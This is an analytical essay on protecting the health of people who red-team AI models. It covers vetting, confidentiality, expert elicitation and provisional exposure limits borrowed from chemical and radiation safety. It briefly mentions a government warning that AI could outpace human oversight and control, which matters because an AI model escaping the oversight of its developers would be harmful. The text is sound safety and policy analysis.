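Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens have long vetted their staff. The US Army's biological personnel reliability programme examines medical and personal records before giving someone access, and staff are then expected to report problems in themselves and their colleagues. An official can suspend access at any time. Since 2013, civilian American laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have also had to assess whether staff are suitable, before and after granting access.

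Supporters of strict vetting can argue that the Army failed to look closely enough at Bruce Ivins, one of its anthrax researchers. The FBI concluded that he had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, but he killed himself in 2008, before any trial. A panel of behavioural experts later found that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it.

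But a programme that looks for people like Ivins will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose one tester in 10,000 would misuse dangerous knowledge, and a screening test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Screening 10,000 testers would flag about 500 harmless people and probably the one dangerous one. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a national reliability programme, partly because there was little evidence that such measures worked.

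Another objection, supported by evidence from aviation, is that these programmes discourage people from admitting they are ill. In a 2022 survey of 3,765 American pilots by William Hoffman and colleagues, 56% said they had avoided health care in some way for fear of losing their medical certificate. The survey covered all kinds of health care, and pilots who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, but it suggests the fear is common.

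The objection is stronger for red-teamers, because the work itself may cause the illness. An employer that withdrew access from everyone who reported nightmares would be penalising people for an injury it helped cause. It would also teach other testers to keep quiet, and a tester who hides their distress is probably a greater security risk than one in treatment.

A developer can reduce this problem by asking about conduct and impaired judgement instead of every diagnosis or visit to a counsellor. The US government moved in that direction in 2016, when it revised the mental-health questions for security clearances. A tester who temporarily loses access should also keep full pay and have a clear way to regain access. A contractor who expected to lose pay would have a strong reason to hide a mental-health problem.

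Vetting also intrudes on people's private lives. The US cybersecurity agency updated its guide to insider threats in September 2026. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that the guide covers access controls and staff departures but also stresses privacy and individual rights. A developer following the guide would have to justify each vetting question.

### What a tester may tell a therapist, a colleague or a regulator

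A non-disclosure agreement that forbids discussing "any aspect of the work" could stop a tester from telling a therapist why they can't sleep. Most employers probably wouldn't enforce it that way, but a worried tester can't be sure.

The conflict is easiest to resolve for disturbing content. Some treatments for trauma ask patients to describe a memory in detail, and describing a violent image to a therapist endangers nobody outside the room. The agreement should therefore let staff do this without asking for permission each time.

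Confidentiality agreements need a narrower exception for technical knowledge, but therapists rarely need the technical details. A biologist can say that she learned something that could help kill many people and can't stop thinking about it, without describing what she learned. An agreement could let testers tell any licensed health professional what they did and how they feel, but not share instructions, working code or ways round safeguards.

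British law already has a model for such an exception. Since October 2025, confidentiality agreements in England and Wales have not been able to stop victims of crime from discussing the crime with certain people, including regulated health professionals, lawyers and close family members. Most red-teamers aren't victims of crime, but an employer could copy this list of people into its own agreements.

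Talking to a therapist can create legal problems for testers. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court protected conversations with psychotherapists from disclosure in federal court, but that doesn't entitle a patient to reveal classified information. A California law passed in 2014 requires therapists to report patients who have knowingly downloaded or viewed sexual images of children. It exempts police and prosecutors but not testers. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court let therapists challenge the law. A tester who has seen such images should talk to a lawyer before describing them to a therapist.

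For classified work, an employer can provide counsellors who hold security clearances, as intelligence agencies do. Testers can then speak more freely, though even a cleared counsellor doesn't need to know how a weapon works. Staff may not trust a counsellor who reports to the people who control their access, so the employer could instead hire an independent practice and agree in writing that the practice will disclose only an immediate danger.

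Colleagues can help too, if testers know who has the same access. A list of those people would let two testers talk over a bad day without guessing what the other is allowed to hear.

Telling a regulator is a separate right. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. That protection doesn't cover contractors. In Britain, an agreement can't stop a worker from making a disclosure protected by whistleblowing law, but a disclosure isn't protected if making it is a crime. The tester from the government institute, who may be bound by official-secrets law, therefore has less freedom than the developer's employees. She needs to know before the test begins which official is cleared to hear a complaint.

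## Expert judgement where there are no data

If the government institute's tester complained to a cleared official, the official would have to decide whether the work was too dangerous before anyone had measured the danger. The person running the four-week test has the same problem on the first morning, so both have to rely on someone's judgement. Researchers have studied how good such judgement is, mostly in fields other than AI.

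### Why a small team cannot measure its own risk

Even if all six testers finish the four-week test unharmed, the true risk could still be as high as 39%. If n testers all run the same independent risk and none is harmed, the upper limit on that risk, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For sixty testers, the limit is still about 5%. A developer that wanted to rule out a risk above 1% would need 299 testers, all unharmed.

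The developer learns little more from a single case of harm. If one of the six testers falls ill, the true rate of illness could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 64%.

These figures are also optimistic, because some people in any workforce are distressed for reasons unrelated to their job. Suppose 10% of comparable office workers have serious distress and red-teaming doubles the rate. Researchers would need about 200 testers and 200 comparison workers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer would probably have replaced its model several times before employing that many testers. It could pool results from several models, but only by assuming that the models are equally harmful to work with, and nobody knows whether they are.

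### Comparison with a known hazard

The quickest way to estimate an unmeasured risk is to start from a similar, measured one. For distress in the four-week test, a manager could start from Spence and DeMarco's finding that 24.4% of one company's moderators had moderate to severe distress. She might lower the figure because the test is short, and raise it because testers write the provocations themselves. Nobody has measured how large either adjustment should be, so two sensible managers could arrive at estimates as different as 10% and 40%.

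Testing experts on two partly similar cases can be better than testing them on one. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives an example from marine biology, where experts had to judge how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently infected. The analysts tested them on the same parasite in a different oyster and on a related parasite in the same oyster. For red-teamers, the two cases could be content moderators, who handle similar material but do a different task, and security staff who stage break-ins, who do a similar task with milder material.

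The quality of a comparison depends on its starting point. *Wishful Thinking?*, a study of how specialists estimate workers' past exposures, finds that many begin by imagining an average exposure and adjust it as they learn more. Their starting points differ, so two specialists who make identical adjustments can reach different answers. A manager can reduce this problem by writing down which group she started from and why. But she can't do this for a hazard that doesn't closely resemble a known one, such as a month of conversation with a highly persuasive system.

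### Presuming danger until someone shows otherwise

OpenAI has treated models as dangerous several times without proof that they were. Its safety framework has a "High" capability level, which requires extra safeguards, and a "Critical" level above it. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August 2026 it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. Less than four weeks later it classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

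The UK's AI Security Institute has applied similar reasoning to the whole industry. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (30 November 2026), the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warn that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*) quotes them as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. On this reasoning, anyone who claims a system is safe has to supply the evidence. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, de Zoete and Burnikell concede that they don't know when or how much development will speed up, and that much of their data comes from developers' own assessments.

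OpenAI and the institute were judging danger to the public, so their conclusions don't apply to staff. A model that can break into a power station's network may show testers only lines of code, while one that falls below every public-danger threshold might still write stories that give a tester nightmares. A developer therefore needs to judge the risk to its testers separately, even if it has already classified the model.

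Almost no risk can be ruled out, so "cannot rule out" is a weak basis for precautions. For example, if six testers use a new office chair without injury, that result can't rule out a 39% risk of injury with 95% confidence. A workable precautionary presumption needs a trigger, such as a plausible way for the model to cause harm together with evidence from a similar hazard. It also needs a stated condition for lifting it, or the precautions could last forever.

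Precautions can also slow development. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that on the day the letter appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Pairing up testers for persuasion sessions would be far less disruptive, so a developer could reasonably do it on much weaker evidence.

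### Asilomar, 1975

Biologists once set precautions by judgement and revised them when they had data. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying this DNA could spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance, and the people working with them would have been the first exposed.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They had no record of harm to work from, so they sorted experiments by how dangerous they guessed each kind to be. They recommended stricter laboratory containment for the more dangerous kinds and postponing the most dangerous. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill.

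In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them considerably from 1979. By then researchers had tested some of the feared scenarios directly. In one experiment they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. These mice were far less likely to be infected than mice given the virus itself.

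Some scientists, including James Watson, later called the original rules an overreaction. The years without an accident don't prove that, because laboratories were following the rules at the time. The mouse experiments are better evidence, since they tested the hazard itself. An AI developer should be equally careful when interpreting an absence of harm in a well-protected red team, which may only show that the protection worked.

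Asilomar is an imperfect model for red-teaming. Biologists could test the risks they feared on mice, but a developer can only learn whether long conversations change testers' beliefs by studying people over time. Many of the scientists at Asilomar also had a conflict of interest, because they wanted to resume the research whose safety they were judging.

### How Cooke's classical model works

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' numerical estimates with their uncertainty. People use it when data are missing, which makes it hard to check whether the experts are right, as the article *Expert Elicitation* notes. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft, developed what he called the classical model, which partly solves this problem by also asking the experts questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know.

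Suppose the developer wants to know what percentage of testers would have moderate to severe distress after four weeks with the new model. Each expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first (the 5th percentile), a 50% chance of being below the second (the 50th percentile, or median), and a 95% chance of being below the third (the 95th percentile). The range between the first and third numbers should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

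The expert also answers test questions in the same format, which should come from the same field and require judgement rather than memory. The studies of moderators could supply some, but an expert who has read a study would remember the figure. Hanea and Nane prefer questions whose answers will be known soon after the exercise. For example, a developer could ask how many members of another red team will report poor sleep in next month's survey.

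The analyst then scores each expert in two ways. The calibration score measures how well the expert's stated percentages match what happened. The three numbers divide the possible answers to each question into four intervals, and over many questions a well-calibrated expert would find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values in them. If s is the share of true values that fell in an interval, p the share that should have, and M the number of questions, the analyst calculates

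2M × the sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s/p).

The result is zero for a perfect match and grows as the two sets of shares diverge. The analyst uses a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to convert it into the calibration score, which is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

An expert could earn a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, which rises as the estimates become more concentrated. The information score uses the same kind of sum, but compares the expert's 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% with the share of the possible range that each interval covers. Hanea and Nane calculate that on a scale from 0 to 100, answers of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, while the wider 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55.

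The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores, sets the product to zero for any expert whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff, and divides each product by the total to get the experts' weights. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

### Two experts and ten test questions

Suppose experts A and B each answer ten test questions. The table counts where the true values fell.

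| Interval | Expected in ten questions | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 5th to 50th | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 50th to 95th | 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

For expert A, the sum is about 0.075. Multiplying by 20 gives 1.5, which corresponds to a calibration score of about 0.68. For expert B, the sum is about 1.06. Multiplying by 20 gives about 21.1, which corresponds to a score of about 0.0001. About one of the ten answers should have fallen outside expert B's ranges, but seven did.

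Expert B was probably too confident, and narrow ranges produce a high information score. If B scores 1.5 for information and A scores 0.6, the products are about 0.41 for A and 0.00015 for B. B therefore gets about 0.04% of the weight, or none with a cutoff of 0.05.

The weights matter a great deal if the experts disagree about the question the developer cares about. Suppose A's three numbers for the percentage of distressed testers are 5, 20 and 50, and B's are 1, 2 and 4. Performance weighting gives practically A's answer, with a median of 20%. Equal weighting gives a median of about 5% and a 95th percentile of about 48%. If the median is the true rate, the chance that at least one of six testers suffers serious distress is about three in four under performance weighting and one in four under equal weighting.

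An analyst who averaged the experts' percentiles instead of their distributions would get 3, 11 and 27, nearly halving the upper end of the range. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) warn against this because it adds prediction error, especially when the experts are weighted equally.

Ten test questions are enough to separate A from B but not to rank two reasonably good experts. Hanea and Nane point out that the best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because half a question can't fall in an interval. In one of their examples, an expert scores 0.39 instead of 0.83 only because four of her medians are exactly right, which moves those answers into a different interval. The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with so few questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 real questions.

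### Performance weights against equal weights

Most experts score badly on calibration when they answer alone. Hanea and Nane collected results for 322 experts, and 73% had calibration scores below 0.05. Combining experts' answers helps a great deal, since fewer than 7% of the combined answers scored that low.

A developer could get much of this benefit by giving every expert the same weight, which requires no test questions. Hanea and Nane compared performance weights with equal weights in 63 studies that had at least ten test questions. Performance weights were clearly better calibrated in 32 studies, equal weights were in five, and neither was meaningfully better in 26. Performance-weighted answers were also more informative in the vast majority of cases. Colson and Cooke found that performance weighting did better in all but one of 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and 2015.

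Critics reply that these comparisons score the weights on the same questions used to set them. Robert Clemen repeated the comparison in 2008 with questions held back from the weighting, and performance weights scored better than equal weights in only nine of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Colson and Cooke later held back a fifth of the questions in their 33 studies, and performance weights scored better in 26, which is very unlikely to be luck. On the held-back questions, however, the performance-weighted answers were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, and scored better overall because their ranges were narrower.

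That trade-off may not suit an employer. An employer setting a limit to protect staff should worry more about the true risk being above the stated range than about the range being wide. A developer could calculate both answers and plan for the more cautious one.

Cooke and colleagues also measured prediction error, and report in a 2019 draft that the medians of performance-weighted combinations improved on a simple average of experts' medians by 43%, and the medians of equally weighted combinations by 29%. On those figures, about two-thirds of the improvement comes from combining experts' full distributions, which any developer can do without test questions.

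The harder problem for red-teaming is that skill on the test questions may not carry over to other questions. An expert who can predict moderators' distress may be poor at predicting the effects of a persuasive model. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well experts can extrapolate to neighbouring subjects.

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, needs no test questions. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. Anonymity would help a contractor disagree with the developer's chief scientist. But experts may converge because they are tired of disagreeing, and without test questions nobody can tell whether their shared answer is reliable.

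A developer can let experts discuss the evidence and then have each of them answer privately. Researchers tried something similar in a reliability assessment for the Australian defence department. The ranges that the average expert was 90% confident in contained the truth only 36% of the time, but calibration improved after the experts held a discussion and estimated again.

### How accurate safety experts have been

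Occupational hygienists, who assess hazards such as dust and fumes at work, often have to judge a worker's exposure before anyone measures it. In a typical experiment, they place a job in one of four categories according to how its high-end exposure compares with the legal or recommended limit. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time. *Use of expert elicitation in the field of occupational hygiene* (Lowry, Fritschi and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier studies in which hygienists were right about 30% of the time without measurements and less than half the time with them. Without measurements, they also tended to underestimate exposure.

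Training improves people's judgements when they have data. In one experiment, researchers taught hygienists simple rules of thumb for estimating the exposure that a worker would exceed only one time in twenty. The share of their judgements from measurements that were correct rose from 46% to 69%, and a significant tendency to underestimate disappeared.

Hygienists can overestimate or underestimate exposure. Lowry and colleagues asked four certified hygienists, each with at least 15 years' experience in mining, to estimate dust exposures at Australian iron ore mines. All four overestimated the most common exposure for every job and type of dust. They overestimated the highest exposure only about half the time, so they often failed to anticipate the worst shifts. Four volunteers can't represent a profession, but a manager who assumes that experts are always too relaxed or always too cautious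 could easily be wrong.

The earlier studies linked experience, training and certification to better accuracy, but AIHA (2021), the American hygienists' professional body, notes that less experienced people are more likely to work systematically. It recommends statistical tools and structured procedures over unaided judgement. A developer could follow that advice by giving every assessor the same checklist and exposure logs.

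These experiments concern exposure and don't test whether hygienists can predict how many people a new hazard will harm. Exposure is the easier of the two for a red team to assess, because software can record it. Predicting harm to red-teamers is probably harder than the hygienists' task of estimating exposure, because hygienists can check their estimates against an air sample the following week.

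### What happened when committees set chemical limits

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body, not a government agency, publishes influential workplace exposure limits for chemicals. Its committee describes them as levels to which nearly all workers can be exposed repeatedly without harm. Two critiques cast doubt on that description.

Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem found in 1988 that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting limits for 104 substances, and were the only documented basis for 15 of them. They asked for copies but mostly failed to get them. Company employees serving as consultants to the committee had also taken primary responsibility for limits on their own employers' chemicals.

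In 1990, S. A. Roach and Stephen Rappaport went through the human studies the committee had cited and compared the exposures with the number of workers affected. Most of the studies found harm even where exposure was at or below the limit. The limits correlated poorly with how many people fell ill but strongly with the exposures the studies had measured. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had tended to set limits at levels industry was already achieving.

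An AI developer could honestly mistake its current practice for a safe one. If its testers already spend 25 hours a week on violent material and nobody has resigned, 25 hours will seem a natural limit. To guard against this, experts could estimate the harm at several levels of exposure before anyone tells them how many hours the testers work on it now.

### Experts have underestimated AI

AI experts have underestimated progress in their own field. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists gave an 8.6% chance of this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark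 results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

These forecasts suggest that a judgement about one model may soon be out of date, but they were about what models can do, so they don't show that experts underestimate harm to testers. If a panel assumes that a model writes only moderately persuasive arguments, its estimate no longer applies when a successor writes much better ones, even if it was accurate at the time. The developer should ask the panel to name the capabilities it has assumed, and reconvene it when a new model exceeds them.

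### Who counts as an expert, and who chooses

No single profession has all the expertise needed to keep red-teamers safe. Clinicians can recognise trauma and judge who is getting worse, but few have treated a red-teamer. Occupational hygienists know how to measure exposure and set limits, but mostly for physical hazards. A virologist can tell whether a protocol works but has no special insight into a colleague's distress. Hanea and Nane suggest considering separate panels when an exercise spans several disciplines. This would suit red-teaming, where one panel could estimate testers' distress and another the danger of what they learn.

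Testers know things that nobody else does, such as which tasks people dread and how often they work late. But a contractor may play down the risk to keep the contract, and an employee who wants shorter hours may exaggerate it. A tester could also give a sincere but badly mistaken answer if the model has persuaded them that it is harmless. These are reasons to include several testers and give them the same test questions as everyone else, but not to leave them out.

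A developer that chooses the panel has a conflict of interest, because a high estimate would slow its tests and could help an injured tester in court. It can influence the result by choosing experts who are less worried about the risk, or by deciding what evidence they see. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a related case, in which Anthropic commissioned METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence from the published version on the grounds that it might help competitors. Anthropic may have had a sound reason, but readers could not check the estimate against that evidence, much as Castleman and Ziem could not check the chemical limits.

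Test questions offer limited protection against this conflict. They can reveal overconfidence, but an expert who answers all ten honestly can still slant the one answer that matters to the client. Weighting experts by their performance on the test questions would then make the problem worse by giving a skilled but compliant expert most of the influence.

In the hypothetical four-week test, the developer could pay for the panel and share the choice of experts with the testers and the government institute. Someone outside the company could write the test questions. Each expert would declare who else pays them. The developer would give all six testers every expert's estimates and reasons before they agree to start. A contractor could then see, for example, if the developer's nominees had put the risk at 2% and the clinicians at 20%.

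## Setting exposure limits before the harmful dose is known

The person running the four-week test has to decide how many hours each tester may spend on violent material, whether a panel puts the chance of serious distress at 2% or 20%. Toxicologists make similar decisions about chemicals, including thousands that nobody has studied properly.

### Deriving a chemical limit

*Occupational hygiene risk assessment at light speed*, a paper on drug-industry workers, defines a chemical exposure limit in the usual way, as the airborne concentration that most healthy workers can be exposed to for eight hours a day, five days a week, over a 40-year working life without significant harm.

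Toxicologists usually start from an animal experiment. They look for the highest dose that caused no harm or, if every dose caused some, the lowest dose that did. They call this the point of departure and divide it by several uncertainty factors, one for each gap in their knowledge:

exposure limit = point of departure ÷ (factor 1 × factor 2 × …)

Toxicologists commonly divide the starting dose by 10 because people may be more sensitive than laboratory animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. They apply further factors if the starting dose caused harm, the experiment was short, or important studies are missing. These numbers are largely conventions. In 1954, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing by 100, and regulators have used the figure ever since.

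In 1993 OSHA used this method for 2-methoxyethanol, an industrial solvent that causes birth defects in animals. It started with 10 parts per million, a level that had not harmed the animals' offspring, divided by 100, and proposed a limit of 0.1 parts per million. The legal limit was 25 parts per million, 250 times higher. OSHA withdrew the proposal in 2003, after industry had largely stopped using the solvent, so the old limit still stands.

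*Setting occupational exposure limits for antimicrobial agents*, a case study of a disinfectant, uses default factors of either 10 or 3 (roughly the square root of 10). It applies one of the factors of 10 because nobody had studied the effects of breathing the disinfectant repeatedly. The resulting limit was close to one the analysts calculated separately from a short inhalation experiment, which is some reason to trust it. A red team can't do either calculation, because no amount of red-teaming is known to be harmless.

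### Bands for untested substances

Most chemicals have no exposure limit either. Lentz, Seaton and colleagues (2019) report in *The NIOSH Occupational Exposure Banding Process for Chemical Risk Management* that the US government's commercial inventory lists more than 85,000 chemicals, but only about 1,000 have an authoritative limit. NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, therefore developed a quicker method that puts a chemical in one of five hazard bands. For dust, band A covers concentrations above 10 milligrams per cubic metre of air. The range for each stricter band is ten times lower, down to band E, which covers 0.01 milligrams or less.

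The method has three tiers. In the first, a safety manager looks up the standard hazard codes that suppliers print on safety data sheets. A chemical that can cause serious or irreversible harm at low doses goes into band D or E, and one that causes reversible harm at higher doses goes into C. Nobody can assign A or B at this stage, so a chemical can't get a mild band just because little is known about it. In the second tier, someone with more training searches toxicology databases, and in the third, experts assess all the evidence. The method covers nine kinds of harm, such as cancer and skin irritation. Each kind gets its own band, and in the first tier the strictest becomes the chemical's band.

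NIOSH checked the method on chemicals that already had limits. The first tier's band was at least as strict as the existing limit for 91% of 606 chemicals, and the second tier's was for 98% of more than 130. This test is weaker than it sounds, because a method that put every chemical in band E, the strictest, would score close to 100%. The existing limits may also be too lax, as Roach and Rappaport argued about the hygienists' limits.

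Drug companies have long used bands for new compounds, because their chemists handle a compound before anyone has tested it much. *Control Banding in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Naumann, 2008) explains that each band has its own engineering controls, working procedures and protective equipment. In schemes with four or five bands, companies commonly put a compound with no data in the third, so chemists start with fairly strict controls. AIHA's *Sharks and Swimmers* describes how the band changes as toxicity data accumulate during a drug's development. Lentz and colleagues' method excludes drugs, because they have useful data of their own. *Considerations for establishing occupational exposure limits for small molecule kinase inhibitors* (Nicholas, Morinello and colleagues, 2026) estimates limits for 86 approved drugs of this type and compiles data on them, including the lowest daily dose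 that treats a patient. That dose is known to affect the body, so a factory worker's exposure should stay well below it.

Nanomaterials, which consist of extremely small particles, pose a similar problem. *Managing Nanomaterials in the Workplace by Using the Control Banding Approach* describes a 2014 international specification for materials whose toxicity is uncertain. Employers following it choose controls, from ordinary ventilation to full containment, based on the material's hazard band and an estimate of how easily its particles get into the air. NIOSH tried six such methods on six nanomaterials. *25 years of research and regulation* reports that the methods seemed cautious enough to protect workers, but that NIOSH wanted more data before calling them validated.

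An AI developer could sort its tests into bands in the same way. It would rate distress, changed beliefs and dangerous knowledge separately and apply the strictest controls that any of them required. A model newly able to generate video would stay in a strict band until a few people had worked with it safely. The developer could not copy the range of concentrations attached to each band, because nobody has measured the equivalent for violent images.

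### The tolerance dose for radiation

Early radiation limits were based on evidence similar to what a red team has. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller estimated the doses that X-ray operators received at several well-run installations in New York. The operators seemed healthy, so he proposed a monthly "tolerance dose" of one hundredth of the dose that reddens the skin.

In 1934 an international committee recommended a limit equivalent to roughly 500 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) per working year. Its successor, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, lowered the limit to about 150 in 1950 and to an average of 50 later that decade. Since 1990 it has recommended an average of 20 a year over five years, about one twenty-fifth of the 1934 figure.

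The early limits were meant to prevent burns and blood damage, which people don't get below a certain dose. Geneticists then found that radiation causes mutations, and studies of atomic-bomb survivors found extra cancers, often decades after the bombing. The commission came to assume that even a small dose carries some risk. It therefore added a rule that employers should keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors, even when staff are below the limit.

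Mutscheller's operators could have seemed healthy while developing cancer. Six testers feeling well after four weeks is similarly weak evidence that the work is safe, especially if guilt can build up slowly. The second rule also applies easily to red-teaming. A tester who can finish a task with two hours of violent content should stop there, even if the limit is five hours.

The comparison is imperfect because nobody has shown that distress resembles cancer in having no safe dose. A few minutes of unpleasant text may do most people no harm. Still, removing exposure that adds nothing to a test has little downside. Pendse and colleagues mention that some conflict journalists think of traumatic images as radiation, and watch their own reactions as a radiographer would watch a dosimeter. They suggest that red-teamers learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more, missing deadlines or doubting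 the point of the work, but they don't propose a limit on hours.

### Measuring the dose in AI testing

A manager has to choose what to measure before setting a limit. Hours per week is the simplest measure, but the evidence for it is mixed. Longer hours were associated with poorer sleep in Zhang and colleagues' survey, though not with worse symptoms among the moderators Gauthier studied.

Zhang and colleagues found that poor sleep correlated more strongly with long stretches without a break than with total weekly hours, so unbroken hours may matter more. But the survey had only 67 respondents, and the plausible ranges for the two correlations overlap (about 0.21 to 0.61 for unbroken hours and 0.13 to 0.55 for weekly hours), so it can't show which measure is better. The median stretch for the whole sample was three and a half hours, more than twice the red-teamers' median, so the correlation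 with unbroken hours depends mostly on people whose sessions are longer than a typical red-teamer's.

Spence and DeMarco asked how often moderators saw content they found distressing. On a secondary-trauma scale that runs from 17 to 85, those who saw it daily scored about nine points higher than everyone else. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less often, so the pattern looks more like a step than the dose–response effect Spence and DeMarco call it. The question also makes cause and effect hard to separate, because someone who is already unwell may find more of the same material distressing and so report more exposure.

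Counting items would capture the pace of work, which counting hours does not. In *The People Behind the Screens*, a 2025 report from the international union federation UNI Global Union, moderators said they watched videos at double or triple speed to meet their targets. A cap on hours wouldn't protect them if their employer raised the speed. But item counts are hard to compare between jobs. A moderator who takes 10 to 30 seconds over each decision gets through 120 to 360 items an hour. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though their employer said it was 70. No study seems to have linked the number of items to symptoms in either job.

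An item count also treats an insult and a beheading alike. A developer could instead give each kind of content a weight for severity, multiply it by the minutes a tester spends on it, and add up the results:

dose = w₁ × t₁ + w₂ × t₂ + …

If graphic torture had a weight of 4 and mild insults a weight of 1, half an hour of exposure to torture content would count the same as two hours of exposure to insults. Zhang's interviewees were more receptive to metrics that combined severity, quantity and time, although they were discussing how employers should measure their productivity, not their risk. The weights are hard to choose. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* asked ordinary internet users how severe they considered different kinds of content. A developer could borrow such ratings, but a fraud scheme may be very harmful to society without being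 distressing to read. The developer would do better to ask its own testers how each kind of content affected them the next day.

The last candidate is whether a tester writes the prompts or only reviews the results. Pendse and colleagues give reasons to think that writing prompts is worse, including some from acting. Actors who played patients with depression or advanced cancer to train medical staff began to have the symptoms in daily life. These case descriptions don't show how common the problem is or how many hours of reviewing would do as much harm as one hour of writing prompts.

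None of these measures has good evidence behind it. For distress, the most defensible choice is probably to cap total hours and session length, and to log the other measures so that someone can later check which ones predict harm. For persuasion testing, the number of consecutive days with the same model may also matter, and staff could log it with no extra work.

### Limits that organisations use or propose

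The best-known proposal comes from UNI Global Union and an alliance of moderators' unions. Context's *'Bosses see us as machines'* reports that the alliance launched in Nairobi in April 2025 and that moderators spend up to ten hours a day reviewing posts. UNI Global Union's protocols, published that June, would limit exposure to "egregious" content to one hour a day and five hours a week.

UNI Global Union says the cap mirrors best practice in emergency response, but its own case study of emergency workers, journalists and child-protection staff gives no hourly figure. The case study comes closest when it notes that some Canadian police and ambulance services rotate staff out of units such as homicide and child abuse "after a set time". UNI also surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than forty workers, but it doesn't derive the cap from their answers. The protocols may still be sensible,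 but the number in them is a judgement by an organisation that represents the workers.

Companies have not explained their limits any better. In March 2018 Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, said the company was limiting its moderators to four hours of disturbing videos a day. She does not appear to have given a medical reason. A former moderator claimed in a 2020 lawsuit that the company often did not keep to the limit.

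OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace-safety agency, recommends limiting exposure to the most burdensome content per hour, day or week, without suggesting a figure. It says distress rises with the frequency of exposure, but relies largely on surveys like Spence and DeMarco's, which can't identify a safe number of hours.

| Group | Limit | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators (UNI Global Union) | 1 hour a day, 5 a week | Emergency-service practice, with no hourly figure |
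| YouTube moderators, 2018 | 4 hours a day | Apparently none |
| Moderators (OSHwiki) | A cap, with no figure | More frequent exposure goes with more distress |
| Canadian police in child-abuse units | Rotation after an unstated time | Preventing chronic exposure |
| Red-teamers | None known | None |

There appears to be no generally used limit on how many hours police examiners spend viewing abuse images. For red-teamers, the closest available figure is the median of 15 hours a week that nine people reported in Zhang's survey, which doesn't show how many hours would have been safe for them.

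Over a five-day week, YouTube's limit comes to 20 hours, four times the unions' figure. Both are far below the 30 to 40 hours that most of Zhang's respondents reported, although those hours included milder material. Whoever chooses a limit also has to decide what happens to pay when a worker reaches it. Two moderators told UNI Global Union that they could switch off the worst content, but then received few or no tasks and no pay for that time. A contractor who lost pay this way would have a strong reason to conceal hours.

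### A provisional limit for the six testers

The following calculation is an illustration, not a recommendation. It applies the chemical method to the four-week test to produce a provisional limit, which is set by judgement before data exist and comes with a rule for revising it.

The manager starts from a reference of 20 hours a week of violent or abusive content, which matches YouTube's four hours a day. She divides by 2 because her testers produce the content instead of only reviewing it, and by 2 again because some people are more sensitive than others:

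20 ÷ (2 × 2) = 5 hours a week

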